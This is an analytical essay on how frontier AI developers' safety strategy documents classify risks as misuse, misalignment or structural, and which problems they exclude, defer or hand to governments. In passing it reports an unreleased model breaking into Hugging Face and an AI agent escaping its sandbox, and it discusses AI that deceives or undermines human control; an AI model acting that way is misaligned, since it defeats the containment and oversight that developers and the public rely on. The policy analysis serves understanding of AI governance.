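# How frontier AI developers' safety strategy documents divide risks, and what they leave out

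## The documents, the three kinds of risk, and the ways a problem can be left out

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have published documents that describe which dangers they expect from advanced AI and what they intend to do about them. No company has a plan for every danger it can name, so each document has limits, which companies state in different ways or not at all.

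*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper names four areas of risk, but it plans only for misuse and misalignment and puts mistakes and structural risks outside its scope. The company might have left a risk out because it thinks the danger is minor, means to address it later, or considers it somebody else's job, and anyone who relies on the paper needs to know which.

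### Strategy documents and safety frameworks

Developers publish two kinds of document that readers easily confuse. A safety strategy document is a company's public statement of which AI risks it sees and how it plans to deal with them. Examples include the Google DeepMind paper and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start from a "core belief" about human control and argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In these documents, developers explain what they believe and intend, and they reserve the right to change their minds. Shah and colleagues, for example, call their approach "exploratory".

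A frontier safety framework is an operating policy built around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. The company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then defines the ability that would make this possible, tests its models for it, and adds protections when a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

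METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve had provisions for revising them.

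A strategy document commits a developer to very little. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including in strategy documents. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and changing its plans does not in itself mean a company lied about them.

Frameworks were voluntary too until 1 January 2026, when California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and "comply with" it. They may rewrite it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes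 the law as relying on companies to devise their own risk practices and giving government the power to check them. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote an extra document to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework is therefore not the document OpenAI has designated under California law, and OpenAI can change it on its own initiative. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun to do so after one of its unreleased models broke into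 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A public dispute in September 2026 over whether OpenAI had complied with California's AI safety law depended on what its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, required. The framework provides for risk tiers in four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to its next three major releases, and that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law each time. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. The framework gives it some room, because it commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of the law, "It's totally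 up to them to choose what the rules are." This slightly overstates the company's freedom, because the Legislature lists ten topics that every framework must cover, but the company writes the rules within those topics and the state can hold it only to what it has written.

### Misuse, accident and structure

The vocabulary that developers use to divide risks owes a good deal to a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which observed that most analysts sorted dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they acted from malice, as with a forged video meant to disrupt an election. An accident meant that an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Analysts proposed to address misuse by keeping powerful tools away from bad actors, and accidents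 by having engineers build systems that people could understand and that would not fail badly in new circumstances.

Later authors often use "misalignment" where the essay uses "accident", but the terms do not mean exactly the same thing. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its developer or users intend. Some developers reserve the term for systems that in some sense know they are doing so, and classify the case of the car that misread the road as a mistake. The Google DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, makes this distinction.

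Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought two categories were too few because both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the tool or the system fails. The chain of causes is usually longer. Their example is the railway system of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. According to a prominent but still disputed interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted.

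They called this third kind of risk structural, and distinguished it by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. It would have in cases of misuse or accident, where the agent might be a criminal or a careless engineer, but it makes little difference to a structural risk. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which event set it off.

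AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it helped one state track another's nuclear submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve AI weapons. Existing pressures can also change how people build AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

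In a simplified case with no identifiable engineers at fault, three companies each test a new model for three months before release. One cuts its testing to two months and wins customers from the others, which cut theirs to six weeks, and the cuts continue until all three test for only two weeks. Then one company releases a model with a fault that a third month of testing would have exposed, and hospitals that rely on the model lose their records. Nobody misused the model. Engineers can repair the fault, but the shortened tests will miss the next one too. If the company had kept testing for three months, its customers would have gone to a rival that tested for two weeks. Even the company that made the first cut is hard to blame, since the others had the same reason to do so. A minimum testing period that bound all three would have helped, but none of them could impose one alone.

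A structural risk can still be someone's fault, and a company that files a problem under structural risk may have helped cause it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test asks what would have changed the outcome, not who was to blame. One can blame the Uber engineers for switching off a brake and still expect whoever replaced them to have faced the same pressure. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, read the word differently in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To him, "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong", whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing.

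This third kind of risk is also the one a developer can do least about by itself. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts for the remedy, and note that regulators often lack money and expertise. Between countries, no authority could impose a rule. A company that writes down only what it can carry out will tend to omit such risks.

### Five ways to leave a problem out

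A company can leave a problem out of a document with or without saying so, and its reasons can be good or bad. The lines in this table are invented.

| Way | Invented line | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | "Job losses are outside the scope of this document." | Does the company give a reason, and does it treat the problem anywhere else? |
| Deferral | "We will turn to AI systems that design their own successors when they are closer." | Which date or event ends the wait? |
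| Severity threshold | "We consider only incidents that could kill more than a thousand people." | Which harms fall below the line? |
| Hand-over | "How fast the industry should move is a question for governments." | Does the recipient have the power to act, and has it agreed to? |
| Silence | "We plan for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control." | Which dangers do others list that are absent here? |

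A sentence in these documents often combines two of these ways of leaving a problem out. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI explains in its governance framework that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It defers the problem by promising further research without giving a date, and it hands part of the problem to national security bodies by saying it will work with them on how to assess the risk.

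Severity thresholds are easy to miss because they look like definitions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The California Legislature uses the same term for a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. A problem can therefore be catastrophic under the law but too small to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. The law also leaves out smaller harms, such as a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack of that summer, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, considered this a mistake.

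If a document never mentions a risk, readers can notice the omission only by comparing the document with others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta's framework, but lists loss of control as a separate risk for Naver and xAI. This omission proves little about what Meta does, since the company may address loss of control in a usage policy or a research programme.

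In 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that an open omission is better than a promise the company will not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. With an open omission, regulators and other researchers can at least see where work remains, if they notice it.

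### Necessary and sufficient

Technical safety work is necessary if AI will not be safe without it, and sufficient if its success would make AI safe whatever else happens. The Uber car had a brake that could have prevented the crash, but the crash happened anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that technical investments are "not sufficient by themselves". Shah and colleagues likewise call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and say effective governance is needed too.

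A reader can miss this distinction even when every sentence in a document is true. If the title promises an approach to safety and the body describes methods against misuse and misalignment, the reader may conclude that the danger is over once those methods work. But the three companies in the testing example could all use those methods successfully and still have strong commercial reasons to cut their tests to two weeks. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and take "not sufficient" to mean "not important". A three-month minimum imposed by regulators would protect the hospitals only if somebody had worked out how to find the fault in that time.

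## OpenAI's strategy statements: from "Planning for AGI and beyond" to its 2026 proposals

OpenAI set out its strategy for advanced AI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. It defined AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and expected three kinds of danger from it: misuse, "drastic accidents" and "societal disruption". The first two match the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found too narrow in 2019. The third overlaps with their category of structural risk, but OpenAI defined it by the harm, while they defined theirs by the cause. If one company's product put a million translators out of work, that would be societal disruption, even though a different decision by that company might have prevented it. Two navies that each adopt faster AI targeting for fear of the other face a structural risk, even if civilian life is not disrupted.

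OpenAI named the three dangers in a single sentence but organized its plans by activity: releasing increasingly powerful systems one after another, making them easier to align and steer, and talking with the rest of the world about governance. To learn what it planned to do about any one danger, a reader has to gather sentences from the whole statement and separate OpenAI's plans from its hopes.

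### Plans and hopes in 2023

OpenAI's plan was firmest for accidents. It said it would develop new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and tests to show when current techniques were failing. In the short term, it would use AI to help people judge the output of more complex models. For example, a programmer who can't check ten thousand lines of code in an afternoon can check the twenty that a second model has marked as suspicious. In the longer term, it would use AI to suggest better techniques. It cited the move from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions more reliably, as an early success. OpenAI could do all of this with its own staff and computers. It also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, but offered no way to measure either.

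"Planning for AGI and beyond" contained less about misuse. OpenAI expected to keep the default behaviour of its products "quite constrained", but planned to make that behaviour easy for users to change. It promised to "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. The downsides it listed were malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers. It did not say how it would weigh these downsides or who would decide that the balance had shifted. The Preparedness Framework later set thresholds for some dangers.

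OpenAI's one plan for societal disruption was to release its systems gradually, so that people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. A single developer can carry out only part of this plan, because it controls the size of its own upgrades but not the speed of the industry. For example, four modest upgrades over two years give a translation agency more warning than one large upgrade at the end, but the agency may have less time in total if each upgrade prompts three competitors to release theirs sooner. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility by including an accelerated race in its list of downsides.

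OpenAI phrased the rest of what *Planning for AGI and beyond* offered on disruption as hopes. It hoped for "a global conversation" about how to govern AI systems, distribute their benefits and share access to them. It also hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on wide limits to how people may use AI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a follow-up from the same year, OpenAI wanted people around the world to set those limits democratically but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

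"Planning for AGI and beyond" also made several recommendations without dates. OpenAI thought that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said it would return to the subject later that year. At some point, developers might also need outside review before they start training a system, and the most advanced of them might need to agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. OpenAI wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size. Three years later, in April 2026, it still described a general system of audits as something to build. It called for standards and a network of auditors, for a future in which a few very capable models would need audits before and after release. By then it had also made voluntary agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain that evaluate models.

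OpenAI's 2023 statement, "Planning for AGI and beyond", explicitly excludes no risks, unlike Google DeepMind's paper, which puts mistakes and structural risks outside its scope. On bias and job displacement, OpenAI wrote that "society will face major questions", that the right answers would depend on the path the technology took, and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. It therefore left these problems to society and deferred them. Its reasons for waiting are fair, since nobody in early 2023 could have drawn up a good retraining programme for 2026, but they apply equally to alignment, which OpenAI planned for anyway.

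### Why alignment would not be enough

Two passages near the end of "Planning for AGI and beyond" make clear that solving alignment would not by itself make AI safe. In the first, OpenAI warns that a misaligned superintelligent system could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too. The regime's system might be perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what the regime intends. Better alignment techniques would then make the danger worse, because the regime could rely on its system to carry out orders that human officers might refuse. The case does not fit comfortably under misuse either, because a regime that built the system itself would be the developer, and so would not be violating a developer's wishes.

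The second passage is about speed. OpenAI thought that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It added that slowing down might matter even if alignment did not require it, "to give society enough time to adapt". Suppose researchers could show that next year's model will follow every legitimate instruction, and that the model can also do most of the work in insurance offices. Even then, only time or public money would help the people who trained for those jobs, or a city that depends on their taxes.

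Neither passage commits OpenAI to anything. OpenAI proposes no measure against autocratic regimes in the passage about them, and in the one about speed it predicts that coordination "will likely be important" but doesn't offer to start it. A hurried reader could easily miss both passages, since the statement's most detailed plan is about alignment.

### What became of the structural safeguards

In 2023, OpenAI addressed one structural problem, the pressure that competition and investors put on a developer. It said it had tried to set up the company so that its incentives favoured a good outcome, citing a cap on what shareholders could earn, control by a nonprofit, and a clause in its Charter about assisting rivals.

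OpenAI's cap on shareholder returns was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary shares, and the company completed the change that October. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, the "OpenAI Group PBC" named in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). The corporation's directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but they can still decide in favour of profit, whereas the cap applied regardless of what anyone decided.

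The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, but in a changed form. In 2023 it could override any for-profit interest, and OpenAI gave the example of cancelling its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. After the reorganisation the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restated the company's commitments in April 2026, mentions the Foundation once, as a source of money for helping society withstand AI's risks.

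The 2018 Charter contained the most unusual of the three promises. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Altman's *Our principles* neither repeats nor withdraws this promise. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI could do this while still competing with those efforts.

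In October 2026, Altman described to employees three routes to developing AI safely that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's Chinese summary of that report, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Altman preferred the first and rejected the third. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while it waited for others to agree. That position is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise, because the promise applies only when another developer is ahead.

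### Three categories of failure in 2025

OpenAI's first statement listed dangers. Two years later, its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defined "three broad categories of failures": human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption.

It counted as misuse any use of AI that violates "laws and democratic values". Its examples were scams, phishing, helping malicious actors do harm on a new scale, and suppressing free speech and thought through censorship, surveillance, political bias or personalised propaganda. This is wider than the usual picture of a criminal who tricks a chatbot. A ministry that uses AI to read its citizens' messages may be complying with its own country's law and may be a paying customer. A developer that trained its own model to favour one party would also be suppressing thought through political bias, even though no outsider had misused the model.

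The category of misaligned AI replaced the "drastic accidents" of 2023. OpenAI defined it as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", and gave examples ranging from actions with unintended bad consequences for the user to undermining human control. Under this definition, an assistant that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder counts as misaligned, so OpenAI's plan covers the case. Google DeepMind's definition is narrower, and it would call the same error a mistake.

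Societal disruption covered the unpredictable effects of rapid change, such as social tension, inequality and shifts in dominant values. OpenAI also warned here that authoritarian countries might pull ahead of democratic ones if they made better use of AGI, because access to it would determine economic success. This was a milder version of its 2023 warning about an autocratic regime. An authoritarian government could thus fall under misuse when it censors and under societal disruption when it grows rich.

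After the definitions OpenAI described its approach under five principles. This table shows what each of them contains on the three categories.

| Principle | Misuse | Misaligned AI | Societal disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embracing uncertainty | Tests for malicious uses; access for trusted users only | Tests for deception; caution about assuming that models are aligned by default | Gradual release, so that society can adapt |
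| Defence in depth | Training against hostile inputs; monitoring; information security | Training models to follow values and instructions | Nothing specific |
| Methods that scale | Models that help to moderate content | Almost the whole principle: using more capable AI to align AI | Nothing specific |
| Human control | Nothing specific | Almost the whole principle: supervision, and the ability to intervene and switch systems off | Public input on how models should behave |
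| Community effort | Shared tests; grants for cybersecurity research | Published research; shared tests | Policy proposals to spread the benefits, one item in a list of eight |

Misalignment appears in all five principles and takes up nearly all of two, while misuse appears in four. Societal disruption appears briefly in three, but the problems OpenAI had used to define it do not come up again. None of the principles includes a measure to counter inequality or social tension, or to keep democracies from falling behind. The wider definition of misuse also had little effect on the plan. Filters against hostile inputs and limits on access work against criminals, but OpenAI described nothing it would do about a government that used its models to censor.

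OpenAI said it would reduce each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today", which explains much of this imbalance. A company can do more about a model's behaviour than about a country's income distribution, so income distribution gets less attention, however large its impact. This rule is reasonable for one company, but if every developer follows it, none will have a plan for the problems that no developer can affect alone.

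OpenAI did say who should handle those problems. It wrote that some disruption might be unavoidable or inseparable from progress, and that "societies will have to find ways of democratically deciding about these trade-offs". This is vague, because "societies" are not an institution that can accept a task or miss a deadline. OpenAI did not name one that could, such as a parliament or a labour ministry.

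### A policy paper for societal disruption

OpenAI became much more specific in April 2026, when it published a 13-page paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". One sentence in the paper repeats the three dangers of 2023 in a new order: "economic disruption", misuse, and the loss of alignment or control. *Welcome to the Machine*, an attack on such proposals by the think tank CEI, opens by quoting that sentence. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) reproduces a longer list from the paper, which separates governments that use AI to undermine democratic values from "bad actors misusing the technology" and adds the concentration of power and wealth. OpenAI acknowledged that the economic gains might go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

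OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the proposals in two groups. Eleven are about the economy, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, taxes that fall more on capital as income from work changes, and health and pension benefits that follow workers from job to job. Nine are about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's effects. Several of these, such as tools to detect misuse in cybersecurity and biology and plans to contain a dangerous model that has got out of control, deal with the other two dangers.

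One of the economic ideas works like a frontier safety framework. A government would define thresholds for AI-driven disruption in advance, and when the economy crossed one, extra support would start automatically, in the form of cash, training or wage insurance. For example, if unemployment among office workers rose by two percentage points in a year, the state might make up half of any lost wages for the following eighteen months. Payments could then begin without months of legislative debate. OpenAI left the thresholds for others to define.

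The paper also reflected a change in how the company thought about safety. In a public discussion reported by Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*, Altman contrasted the new thinking with "classical AI safety thinking", which assumed that developers could align a small number of systems and manage them in isolation. The speakers still considered it necessary to test and restrict models, but thought this would not be enough if other developers released systems with fewer controls. On biological risks, Altman argued that limits on what a model will answer must be backed by systems for detecting outbreaks and responding quickly, which would help no matter which company's model or which human expert had been involved in an outbreak.

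OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) commits the company itself to rather little. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and says OpenAI will collect feedback, hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and fund a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants worth up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Almost everything else in the paper is work for governments or for the industry as a whole. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, had stopped accepting new ones and was choosing possible grant recipients.

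The OpenAI (2026) public policy agenda, published on 3 June, made the most ambitious economic ideas a more distant prospect. For workers, the company supported training, AI literacy, regional centres that bring employers and colleges together, and help for small businesses that adopt AI. It placed portable benefits, tax reform, wealth funds and adaptive safety nets in "a more ambitious" agenda that it was committed to developing with policymakers. On catastrophic risks, it backed the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wanted Congress to pass a federal framework that would override state rules on the same risks. These proposals are specific enough for a legislator to start drafting from, while those on economic disruption offer little more than training schemes.

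### Whether a separate paper fills the gap

Readers disagreed about the April paper from the start. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* judged it more comprehensive than anything governments had produced, while critics cited in Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) saw it as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

The 2026 paper fixes one fault of the earlier statements, which was their vagueness about what society should decide. In 2025 OpenAI had told "societies" to decide about trade-offs, and in 2026 it said what they might decide: whether to create a fund, what to tax, and when support should start. People can now dispute these proposals or point out that no government has adopted them. OpenAI also made it explicit that it was handing the risks over to policymakers. It wrote that it was highlighting them "to raise awareness of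 the need for policy solutions", so the twenty ideas should not be read as a list of things OpenAI is going to do.

OpenAI stopped linking disruption to its own behaviour. In 2023 it listed social and economic disruption among the reasons it might change its release plans. The thresholds it proposed in 2026 trigger payments by the state. If office unemployment rose by two points, the government in the example above would start topping up wages, and OpenAI could still release its next model on schedule. The safety statements contain hardly anything on disruption, and the policy paper treats it as a cost that the public will manage. OpenAI doesn't say in either place how much disruption would make it slow down.

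OpenAI did discuss slowing down for society's sake that June, in a plan for its next phase. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". Their first of three goals for OpenAI itself was to build an automated AI researcher, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. They also believed that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress. OpenAI would therefore be building the technology it expected to drive that pace, while coordinating a slowdown would be left to an organisation that did not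 yet exist.

### The proposal for agreed limits

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause shows that a developer can slow down on its own for a while. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also wrote in September that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models by itself if necessary, but that it could not do the job alone and the world would need international coordination to enforce safety standards.

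On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this thought into a proposal to other developers, *People must remain in control of the future*. It has two principles. The first is that there should be what OpenAI called "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Frontier safety frameworks already work this way within single companies, but the proposal adds thresholds shared by all the leading developers.

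Altman and Brockman want rules that bind everyone, for the same reason that the three companies in the testing example needed a common minimum. The proposal is therefore OpenAI's most direct attempt so far to deal with a structural risk, and it also contains the company's clearest statement that alignment is not sufficient. They warned that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", a system vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2023 OpenAI's reason for slowing down an aligned technology was that society needed to adapt. The reason now was that people might be unable to tell what such a system was doing, or to correct it if they had been wrong about its alignment.

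Shared limits require a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability the model assigned to each correct next piece. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a better model scores lower. If a model assigned probabilities of one half and one eighth to two correct words, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

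Pachocki (2026) defended the choice in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques build on the results of that training, so a measure of prediction should track the source of progress. He published OpenAI's own scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

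Perplexity has weaknesses as the basis for a rule. Faisal reports that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between companies. A score depends on the text as well as the model, and computer code, for example, is more repetitive than conversation. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, which outsiders do not have. Perplexity also misses what a model gains by reasoning in steps before it answers. Two models could have the same score while one solves much harder problems, and a limit based on perplexity alone would not distinguish between them. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which reduces the problem, but developers would have to agree on those evaluations too.

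Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day, whereas Faisal found no mention of government involvement in OpenAI's post. Without an independent body to enforce the limits, the proposal faces the problem it is meant to solve, because each developer would have to trust that the others were reporting honestly and holding back, and the one that cheated would gain the most.

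The limits would also do little about societal disruption in OpenAI's sense. The company wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what models do. A model whose every step was open to inspection would easily pass, and it could still put the million translators out of work. OpenAI comes closest to the broader issue when it says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't say how society would decide.

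## Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety": two sources of risk and three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared in March, the month after OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI had named three dangers: misuse, accidents and societal disruption. Anthropic named two sources of risk, the technical alignment problem and the disruption that rapid AI progress would bring.

Anthropic compared the alignment problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice rarely spots a grandmaster's. People checking the work of a far more capable AI system would be in the novice's position, and if the system's goals conflicted with theirs, the consequences "could be dire".

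Anthropic expected fast AI progress to disrupt employment, the wider economy and "power structures both within and between nations". It thought these changes could be catastrophic in their own right and could also make it harder to build AI carefully. It predicted that the two sources of risk would compound each other in many ways that were hard to foresee. For example, a government that fears a rival's lead might press its developers to release in spring a model that they had meant to test until autumn. If the model has a hidden flaw, the rivalry has made an alignment failure more likely. That failure could then intensify the rivalry by frightening the other government into hurrying its own programme.

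Anthropic's idea of disruption is closer than OpenAI's to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, because it includes competitive races that lead companies or states to deploy systems they can't trust, as in the example of the three companies that kept cutting their tests.

Anthropic mentioned intentional misuse only as one of the present-day problems that would remain if alignment proved easy, not as a third source of risk. A terrorist who persuades an otherwise reliable model to help with a pathogen fits neither source well, since the model has no hostile goals and the economy need not have changed. The case could count under alignment, because Anthropic wanted its models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and a harmless model would refuse, but that would leave out defences outside the model, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA. Anthropic did include mistakes in the alignment problem.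 It warned of catastrophe both from systems that pursue dangerous goals and from systems that make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high.

### What Anthropic would do in each scenario

Anthropic did not know whether alignment would be very easy, impossible, or somewhere in between, and it divided this range of difficulty into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely because methods that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. The main risks are then larger versions of familiar ones, such as toxic output and misuse, along with structural risks such as harm from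 widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected its alignment work to matter much less in this case, mostly bringing forward useful applications and reducing some near-term harms. It said it "may also pivot" to helping policymakers with the structural risks, which would probably be among the largest that remained.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, look for safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread those methods to other developers. If the problem turned out to be on the easier side, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI. If it was harder, the most promising approach seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations take place inside a model.

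In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together to prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic version, developers would halt AI progress while safety researchers caught up. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. It therefore resolved to assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

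Because Anthropic couldn't tell which scenario was real, it argued for a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three, covering both techniques for making AI systems safer and ways of measuring how safe they are. For example, one team might train a model with a new method while another tries to prove that the model is hiding something. The developer could use the second team's tests as grounds to trust the method if it works, or as evidence to persuade governments that development should stop if every method fails. Anthropic expected this research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where success is possible but far from assured.

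Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. This plan became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The three scenarios differ only in how difficult alignment is. Anthropic did not describe mild or severe versions of disruption, although disruption could vary independently. Alignment might be easy while half of all office workers lose their jobs within three years, and "optimistic" would then be an odd name for the result. Or alignment might be very hard while companies adopt AI so slowly that the economy has decades to adjust. A portfolio spread across levels of alignment difficulty does not hedge against uncertainty about disruption.

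### Whether structural work can wait

Anthropic wrote only that it "may also pivot", which is not a commitment, but the phrase implies that alignment comes first, with a larger effort on structural risks if alignment turns out to be easy. Its reason was that when safety failures are very unlikely, structural risks make up most of the remaining risk. That is true, but structural risks could be just as large when alignment is hard, even if they are a smaller share of the total.

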